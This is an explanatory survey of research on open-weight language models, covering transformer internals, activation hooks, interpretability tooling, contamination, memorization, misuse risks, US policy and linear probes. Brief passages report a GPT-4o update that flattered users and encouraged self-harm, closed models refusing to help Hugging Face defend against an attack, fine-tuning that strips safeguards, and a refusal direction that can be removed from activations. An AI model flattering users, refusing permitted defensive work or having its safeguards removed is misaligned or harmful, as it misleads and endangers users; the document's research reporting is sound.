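# Research on open-weight language models: internal representations, decoding and uncertainty

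## What can a researcher see and change in a model with public weights?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network in which a stack of similar layers turns the text so far into those probabilities. Training sets the numbers the layers compute with, usually billions of them, which are called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the output, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others publish them for anyone to download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) traces the main open-weight releases from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

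Researchers who have a model's weights can run it on their own machine, pause the computation at any step, copy the intermediate values, change some of them and let it continue. It is harder to say how far this helps anyone understand a model or rely on its answers, because that depends first on what the steps are.

### One prompt, from text to next token

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google with 34 layers. A good continuation is "eight legs", and the obvious way to reach it is through the word "spider", which does not appear in the prompt.

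A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the program looks up the row for each token in the prompt. Each row is a vector of a few thousand numbers, and its length is the model's width. The row is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a Llama-style model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

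Every layer then makes two additions to the residual stream, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector. In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), slightly simplified, the state after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the MLP takes as its input the stream with the attention output already in it.

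Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. To update one position, a head multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by two further matrices to get a key and a value for each. The head then takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by the square root of the head's dimension, which gives one score per position. A softmax (worked through below) turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full algebra.

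Because attention heads use information only from the current and earlier tokens, the vector at the last token, "has", is the only one that can contain information from the whole prompt. Many experiments therefore record activations there.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the model's width. Researchers usually call the entries after the non-linear step the model's neurons.

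The picture of a running vector that every block adds to comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier block. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some block cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. They also considered a transformer with no layers, which could predict the next token only from the current one. It would learn little beyond common token pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Given the spider prompt, it would have to predict the next token from "has" alone.

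After the last layer, the program rescales the final vector (normalization, which also precedes each block) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the multiplication is linear, the logit for "eight" is a sum of one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. Ferrando and colleagues use this split to measure how much each component contributed directly to a prediction. The split is exact only if one treats the rescaling factor as a constant. The factor depends on the whole vector, so changing one component also slightly changes the scale of all the others.

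Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "eight", "six" and "four", with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 2 | 7.389 | 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665 |
| six | 1 | 2.718 | 2.718 / 11.107 = 0.245 |
| four | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 / 11.107 = 0.090 |

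The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's is always e (about 2.7) times as likely. Software often reports the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability or logprob, which is about −0.41 for "eight".

A decoding rule then chooses one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Other rules reshape the distribution, for instance with a temperature setting, and then draw from it at random. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again for the next one, until the network produces a stop marker or the text reaches a length limit. The program keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory (the KV cache) instead of recomputing them at every step. The probability of a whole answer is the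 product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

### Places to record and places to interfere

The weights are the same for every prompt. A researcher can inspect a weight matrix without running the model, or edit it to change the model's behaviour on all later inputs. Activations exist only while the model runs and differ with every prompt and position. They include the residual stream after each layer, the queries, keys and values, the attention weights, the output of each head and the neurons in each MLP. A researcher can save any of them, set some to zero, add a vector to them or swap in values from a run on another prompt.

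Computing gradients requires a second pass, backwards through the network. A gradient measures how fast an output, such as the logit for "eight", would change with each number in an earlier vector. Ferrando and colleagues describe the most common use of gradients, estimating how much each input token mattered to a prediction. They also report that raw gradients are noisy and can be near zero even for a token that matters. Methods such as integrated gradients reduce these problems by averaging gradients over many points between a neutral input and the real one.

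A researcher can use the logits to compute the model's whole distribution over next tokens, including the probabilities of tokens that never appear in the answer. The decoding rule is ordinary code outside the network, so a researcher can replace it without changing the weights.

### How hooks work

Developers write most open models in PyTorch, a Python library that represents a network as nested modules. The model contains layers, each layer contains an attention module and an MLP module, and so on down to single matrices. A researcher can attach a function, called a hook, to any module. The hook runs just before or after the module and receives its input or output. It can record these numbers or change them. Changing them is called an intervention, and everything downstream then computes with the changed values.

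In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues changed the output of Llama 3.1 8B by setting the values of three neurons. They ran the model on the prompt "The truth is the" and placed a hook just before the final matrix of the MLP in layer 16. At the last token, the hook set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10, which changed the output from "truth" to "lie". Further experiments would be needed to find out whether these neurons also invert the answer when the model runs normally.

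*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) details the limits of plain hooks. A hook reaches only the boundaries of a module, so it misses anything that the module computes and discards inside. For example, fast attention code fuses several operations into one and never stores the table of attention weights, so a hook cannot copy it. Hugging Face's standard library can return logits, attention weights and the hidden states between layers on request, but not every intermediate value.

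Recording a model's internal values can also change its output. Yu and colleagues inserted recording points into a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compared its output with that of the unmodified model. Most recording points left the output identical to the last bit. Those on the queries and keys changed it slightly when the model ran in 16-bit numbers, because saving a value rounds it where the optimized code would have kept more digits. The difference disappeared when the model ran in 32-bit numbers.

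### Research software

NNsight is an open-source library that handles most of the hook-writing. The user writes ordinary PyTorch lines inside a marked block, where NNsight exposes the inputs, outputs and gradients of every module. It runs nothing until the block ends, when it assembles the lines into a graph of operations and inserts that graph into the model's own computation. The experiment with the three neurons takes six lines with hooks and three with NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a standard intervention on Llama 3.1 8B in four such libraries, and all took about a third of a second for a batch of 32 examples, so speed is not a strong reason to prefer one over another. One of the four, TransformerLens, took about three times as long as the others to load a model, probably because it first converts the weights into a common format.

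These libraries suit experiments better than heavy use. Companies that serve a model to many people run it on an inference engine, a program built for speed, such as the popular open-source vLLM. vLLM gains some of its speed by giving up access to internal states. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in from IBM that restores part of that access. A configuration file specifies the layers, heads or token positions of interest. In passive mode the plug-in saves the chosen states without affecting generation, and in active mode it alters them as the model writes. The current version can capture hidden states, queries and keys, and can steer the model by modifying the hidden states of chosen layers. Because the attention table is missing, the plug-in recomputes the attention weights afterwards from the saved queries and keys.

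According to the technical report by Ko and colleagues, users of the plug-in must work out beforehand which internal states matter, a step outside the project's present scope. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* makes a broader claim, that the plug-in diagnoses which connections in a model cause an error.

Recording activations does not have to slow a model much. Yu and colleagues copied activations to a separate buffer while the model kept computing. This slowed the model by 0.4% to 6.8% on batches of stored prompts and by about 6% on average with moderate live traffic.

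### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

None of these tools works without the weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the whole next-token distribution for any input. A closed model, in the sense used from here on, is one that users can reach only through its provider's interface, which returns text and at most a few probabilities. (Michaelov and colleagues draw the line more strictly and allow a closed model text only.)

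Fewer closed models now return even those few probabilities. Google's Gemini models returned logprobs up to version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI has dropped them for its reasoning models. When that benchmark tested closed models, it had to leave out every method that needs token logprobs, which left eight methods.

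A fully open model comes with its final weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A current example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what the release includes, such as the training logs. Some releases fall between weights-only and fully open. Lambert gives the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data but not all of it.

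| What a researcher can get | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | yes | yes | yes |
| Next-token probabilities | a few per token, or none | all | all |
| Decoding rule | the provider's settings only | any | any |
| Activations, to record or alter | no | yes | yes |
| Gradients | no | yes | yes |
| Weights, to inspect or edit | no | yes | yes |
| Training data, code and checkpoints | no | partly or not at all | yes |

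The stage of training that the published weights come from also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text. Olmo 3's base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on long documents (50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the larger one). Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues first trained the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization), and finally by reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the result. The spider prompt suits a base model because it is a sentence to finish rather than a question, and *J-Space* used the base version of Gemma.

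Developers do not always publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model. Alibaba has not published the base version of Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, so nobody outside the company can compare the model's activations before and after post-training.

### Memory

To run a downloaded model, a researcher needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. The weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Most models store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters need about 16 GB. (Some tools, such as *LLM Memory Calculator*, use GiB, units of 2^30 bytes, and would show 14.9.) Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running a model takes around 20% more memory than the weights alone, or about 19 GB here. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the memory needed for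 the weights but may reduce performance.

Saved activations take up a lot of storage. In a model with Gaperon's dimensions, one residual-stream vector has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, and the vectors from all 32 layers take about 262 KB per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 262 MB, and ten thousand such prompts take 2.6 TB. Keeping only the last token of each prompt reduces that to 2.6 GB. This is a practical reason, in addition to the one about attention, for studies to record only that position.

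Training a model takes far more memory than running it. *GPU Estimate*, a guide from the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), gives a rule of thumb of 40 GB per billion parameters, or 320 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. Gradients for the weights account for about 16 GB of that.

The largest models require expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 810 GB of memory in 16-bit form, or eleven of NVIDIA's 80 GB H100 processors. A KV cache for the longest text the model accepts adds 123 GB and requires a twelfth processor. The processors alone cost about $300,000. This cost probably helps explain why many interpretability researchers still study weaker models. In a sample of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those that had appeared since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU,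 a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%.

They address the cost with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service that keeps large models loaded on shared processors in Illinois. A user writes an experiment in NNsight and adds the setting "remote=True", and NDIF runs it and returns only the values the user chose to save. In their tests, this outperformed loading the model on one's own hardware for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The available models include Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, and users can request others, including training checkpoints. Access is free, but only researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one are eligible, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Others can run NNsight on their own hardware.

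## Why study open models, and what can they not show?

Researchers can use closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude without buying hardware to run them. They can send questions through a website or a programming interface (API), and many now base published work on the replies. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are nevertheless unsuitable for most research about language models. They are concerned about conclusions meant to hold beyond a single run, such as that a model will behave the same way next month, or that it beats another model because of how its developers trained it.

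### Three problems with closed models

A finding about a model is of little use if the model's name later refers to something else. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. Providers update models without changing the name, sometimes without an announcement, and eventually withdraw old ones. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one version from March 2023 and another from June, and on a test of whether numbers are prime, scores changed by as much as 60% from one to the other. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 half of that comparison, because both versions are gone. Some providers do offer dated versions, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that also promises to keep them available. A downloaded model stays as it is, although its developer can still remove the public copy. They therefore advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded it and to store a copy. (Even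 identical weights can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.)

The credit assignment problem arises because a product such as ChatGPT contains more than a language model. The provider may add hidden instructions to the prompt, filter the answer, run a web search or use an undisclosed decoding rule. An outsider who sees only the final text cannot tell which part produced it. For example, a language model connected to a calculator is better at arithmetic than the same model alone, and a user could easily mistake the calculator's accuracy for the model's. Hidden instructions also make products harder to compare, since small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers considerably. With open weights, a researcher can run the language model by itself.

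Researchers could not answer many questions about a model that returned only text, even if it were stable and had nothing attached to it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem. One of their examples is a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work and water would not, but neither may be the model's first choice. A researcher with the whole next-token distribution can check whether "leaves" is more probable than "water". Asking a chatbot which word makes more sense also tests its skill at answering questions about sentences, which favours larger and more heavily post-trained models. Similarly, a chatbot can write that it is 90% sure of a medical diagnosis, but this figure may not match the probability the model gave to the diagnosis.

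How much the three problems matter depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Michaelov and colleagues sort the possible goals as follows.

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | yes | yes |
| Produce solutions that someone can check | yes | yes |
| Evaluate a model | only in principle, if versioning is solved | yes |
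| Compare models | only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | only in principle, if all three problems are solved | yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | no | sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The top two rows cover much important work. If a closed model writes a mathematical proof and someone verifies it, the proof remains valid whatever happens to the model afterwards. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on how AI products affect people. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, so a study of their persuasiveness or harms should test the versions on the market. One harmful answer from a deployed chatbot can matter even if nobody can reproduce it.

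### What researchers do with the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at what researchers had used open and closed models for. They picked eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, and searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one in the title or abstract. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers. They kept a paper only if it used the model in a way that required the weights, and recorded a use only if they could quote a passage as evidence. Of the 557 papers they reviewed, 258 qualified (242 after removing duplicates).

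For comparison, Miller and colleagues collected 137 papers that used closed models (135 after removing duplicates). They found 129 of these through a similar search for GPT-4 and Claude 3. All 129 involved prompting, and none fine-tuned the model. Because OpenAI allowed some fine-tuning, they also searched for examples of it and found eight, all with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

They sorted everything into eight kinds of use. Five require the weights, two mostly do, and one does not.

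| Use | Requires weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) | mostly | 67% |
| Examination of parameters or internal processes | mostly | 27% |
| Compression (making the model smaller or less precise) | yes | 27% |
| Modification (other changes, such as extending the length of text it can handle) | yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text | yes | 8% |
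| Combination of models or their parts | yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | yes | 1% |
| Prompting | no | not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. Fine-tuning and examination are marked "mostly" because OpenAI's API allows a limited form of each. In June 2025 a user could upload at most 512 MB of training data, adjust a few settings and monitor three statistics during training. OpenAI had lowered the limit from 1 GB during the CSET study, which illustrates the risk of basing a research programme on someone else's API.

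These figures show how varied the uses are, but they can't be used to estimate how often research on open models needs the weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model. The papers they reviewed date from 2019 to 2024, and 49 of the 258 concern GPT-2, so the study largely predates today's reasoning models and agents. Only about a quarter of the papers examined a model's internals. Much of the rest is engineering, such as adapting models to chemistry or fitting them onto a phone, and tells us little about whether a model's answers are reliable.

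### The distance to the strongest models

One objection to studying open models is that the best models are closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using an index of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

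Michaelov and colleagues reply that a high reported score is not a good enough reason to choose a closed model, since the score itself is subject to the three problems. This argument is more convincing for explanations of how a model succeeds, which require access to the model's internals, than for claims about what language models cannot do. A stronger closed model may succeed at a task where an open model fails, so a study of open models alone cannot establish that language models are unable to do it.

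The models whose internals researchers study are also further from the frontier than a gap of three months suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 2 bytes each, the parameters would take up 6 TB, enough to fill 75 processors with 80 GB of memory each. Compressed to half a byte each, they would still need 19 processors. By comparison, most of the open models in the CSET study have between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

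There are cheaper ways to use open models than buying processors. Michaelov and colleagues point to companies that host the models and charge for use. The user knows exactly which model is running, and some of these services return log-probabilities. NDIF and a European counterpart, eDIF, provide access to internal states. But the 405-billion-parameter Llama that NDIF hosts is only about a seventh of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid studying models of moderate size, though it remains a barrier to experiments inside the largest open models.

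### From one model to another

Most researchers work on smaller models, so it matters whether their findings hold in other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this on Pythia, a family of small models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained some sizes several times from different random starting points, called seeds. Trott followed attention heads that attend to the previous token, in models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads developed similarly during training across seeds, but their location in the network was less consistent. In larger models, they appeared earlier and became stronger.

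*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that the 14-million-parameter Pythia learned to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words along almost the same path across random seeds. However, the layer containing the most important attention heads varied markedly. It therefore seems safer to generalize a claim that such models develop heads with a certain function than a claim about a particular head in a particular layer.

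*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the activations of models from different families using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. The score was 0.875 in the layers before the models settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper therefore predicts that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, but that findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not.

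Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, are more optimistic. They tried to move research tools directly from one model to another. One tool was a refusal direction, a vector that makes a model more likely to decline a request when added to the residual stream and less likely when removed. For each of 110 pairs of models, drawn from five families and ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other, and used the map to translate the vector. Tools transferred better when the prompts used to fit the map covered the relevant kind of text.

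The two results are compatible. Rotations do not change a CKA score but some other linear distortions do, so a low score does not rule out a good linear map. Outsiders cannot use this method to carry a finding over to Claude or GPT, because fitting the map requires activations from both models. Researchers have reproduced on an open model a method that Anthropic first used on Claude, which provides some evidence in the opposite direction. Otherwise, a claim that a closed model works like an open one is an extrapolation that only the closed model's provider can check directly.

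### Weights without training data

According to the table of goals above, an open-weight model is sufficient for evaluation. But Michaelov and colleagues caution later in their paper that a score may be misleading if the training data included the test questions, a problem called contamination. The weights do not come with a list of the training data. Researchers also need that data to confirm that a model is reproducing a memorized passage.

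*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the difference that access to training data makes. Its experiments on OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used 634 passages that the model reproduced and the researchers found in its training data. Meta has not released Llama 2's training data, so the researchers had to use a substitute collection of text and could not confirm that the model had trained on any given passage. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) presents a memorization test that needs the complete training data, which rules out most open-weight models. Making released data searchable also takes storage and computing time. An index of Olmo 3's pretraining data filled 52 TB and took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours to build.

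Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for contamination that ordinary filters miss. Developers usually remove training items that share strings of text with a test question, but this can leave semantic duplicates, which teach the solution in different words. The researchers turned all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data into vectors, selected the items closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates. When checked against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge missed many duplicates and seldom flagged a false one, so the study's counts are probably too low.

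They found duplicates of every test question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. No standard filter they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. They also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

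Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no duplicates in the data they had searched, to test whether semantic duplicates raise scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by duplicates of half the MuSR questions. After five passes through the data, there was no difference between the two models on the other half of the questions, for which the contaminated model had seen no duplicates. After ten passes, the contaminated model scored 11.4 percentage points higher on those questions, partly because the clean model had gotten worse. Two Qwen models gained about as much, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

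The Qwen experiments required only weights, because the researchers could compare a clean and a contaminated version of the same model. They could measure how contamination affects a score, but without Alibaba's training data they could not tell how much contamination Qwen already had or how far it explains the scores of existing Qwen models. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, which would punish its developers for letting others inspect it.

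Checkpoints let researchers study when a model learns something. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints from each of several Olmo, Pythia and LLM360 models to trace the order in which skills emerge. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used Pythia checkpoints to study memorization. They counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding. They then measured how well each checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model predicted these passages. By step 256, the model predicted memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data better than comparable unmemorized ones. For rarer memorized passages, this happened by step 1,000, still within the first 1% of training.

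Even Pythia's release is incomplete, because EleutherAI did not publish the optimizer states, which are running averages that determine the size and direction of each training update. Eichin and colleagues had to estimate one of these averages and leave out another, so they analysed simulated updates rather than the real ones.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing weights also makes them available to people who don't want them for research. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Users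 of an open-weight model can also switch off its filters and remove its trained safeguards by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say that people are already circulating thousands of models with deliberately disabled safeguards, and that no developer can monitor how these are used.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models, much of the worry is about hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

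Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, agree that a release can't be undone, but note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes expertise and a lot of hardware. They therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. (Some of the team work for Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which develops GLM.) The same requirements keep most academic researchers from working with the largest models. Open models can also help defenders. In its overview *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the industry analyst firm RedMonk reports that Hugging Face asked closed models for help during an attack on its systems. They refused because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM.

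Developers can try to remove dangerous abilities before release. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits. Casper and colleagues report that a related approach, filtering the training data, greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats in some studies but did not work in one attempt with gpt-oss.

Not every model has to be public for researchers to study it. NDIF already lets researchers experiment on models without holding the weights, and a closed provider could in principle offer similar access. Miller and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen on a large scale, because deeper access could expose a company's intellectual property. For the most dangerous future models, controlled access seems better than release. For models that are already public, restrictions would burden researchers who follow the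 rules without removing the copies that others hold.

### What new rules could mean for researchers

In 2026 the American debate over open models centred on Chinese ones, which include most of the strongest. In late July, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to RedMonk. By the end of the following week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of the signatories build products on open models or sell the hardware to run them.

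In a joint report issued in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and call for building an American alternative. This warning is a reason for caution and for independent researchers to examine the weights. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the report's examples of companies that use Chinese models.

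Neither initiative is aimed at universities, but a ban on companies would probably affect them too. Half of the papers in the CSET study had at least one author from a company, and academics who cannot run a large model themselves depend on companies to host it. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that American researchers need capable open models made in the United States, along with the data and code behind them. Ai2 makes such models, but the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Without Chinese models, the most capable open weights available to researchers would be Amazon Ergo's, which are about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three.

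## What can be read from a model's activations?

A researcher who has a model's weights can copy the residual stream at any layer and token, but the copy is an unlabelled vector of several thousand numbers. One way to interpret it is to train a probe, a small classifier that tests for a property chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is true. Another is to use a lens, which turns the vector into a ranked list of words. The researcher does not have to choose a property first, so the list may include words they did not expect.

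### Linear probes

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length and b is a single number. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 2, the probe's output is 0.88, and if it is −2, the output is 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to fit labelled examples and leaves the language model as it was. Because w·h grows as h moves in the direction of w, a successful linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space that goes with the property.

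In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that represents truth in Meta's Llama 2 models. They built sets of simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and labelled each statement true or false. They ran the model on every statement and saved the residual stream at the closing full stop, where an earlier experiment had suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used layer 15. They trained each probe on 80% of one set, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on other sets.

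The usual training method is logistic regression, which searches for the w and b that best fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark also tried a method that needs no search. They averaged the activations of the true statements (μ₊) and those of the false statements (μ₋), and took the difference:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

This difference-of-means probe avoids a weakness of logistic regression. If the directions for truth and topic in activation space are not at right angles, a change of topic also moves the activation a little along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this interference, which helps it classify similar statements, but w then no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means has no such tilt as long as topic varies independently of truth. When testing on statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark add the tilt by multiplying the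 difference of means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix.

In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate on new datasets as the alternatives. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found them reasonably accurate, though logistic regression did better and small neural networks did worse than linear probes. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model it tested. But *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that small neural networks beat linear probes at every layer, so a single direction probably does not always capture all the relevant information.

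### What a high score means

A probe can learn a task by itself if it has enough examples and the activations identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo cannot have learned anything about the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

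| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large network also learned the random tags almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify from it.

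*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best model for the control task would only memorize each word's tag, so the task is a poor imitation of a language task.

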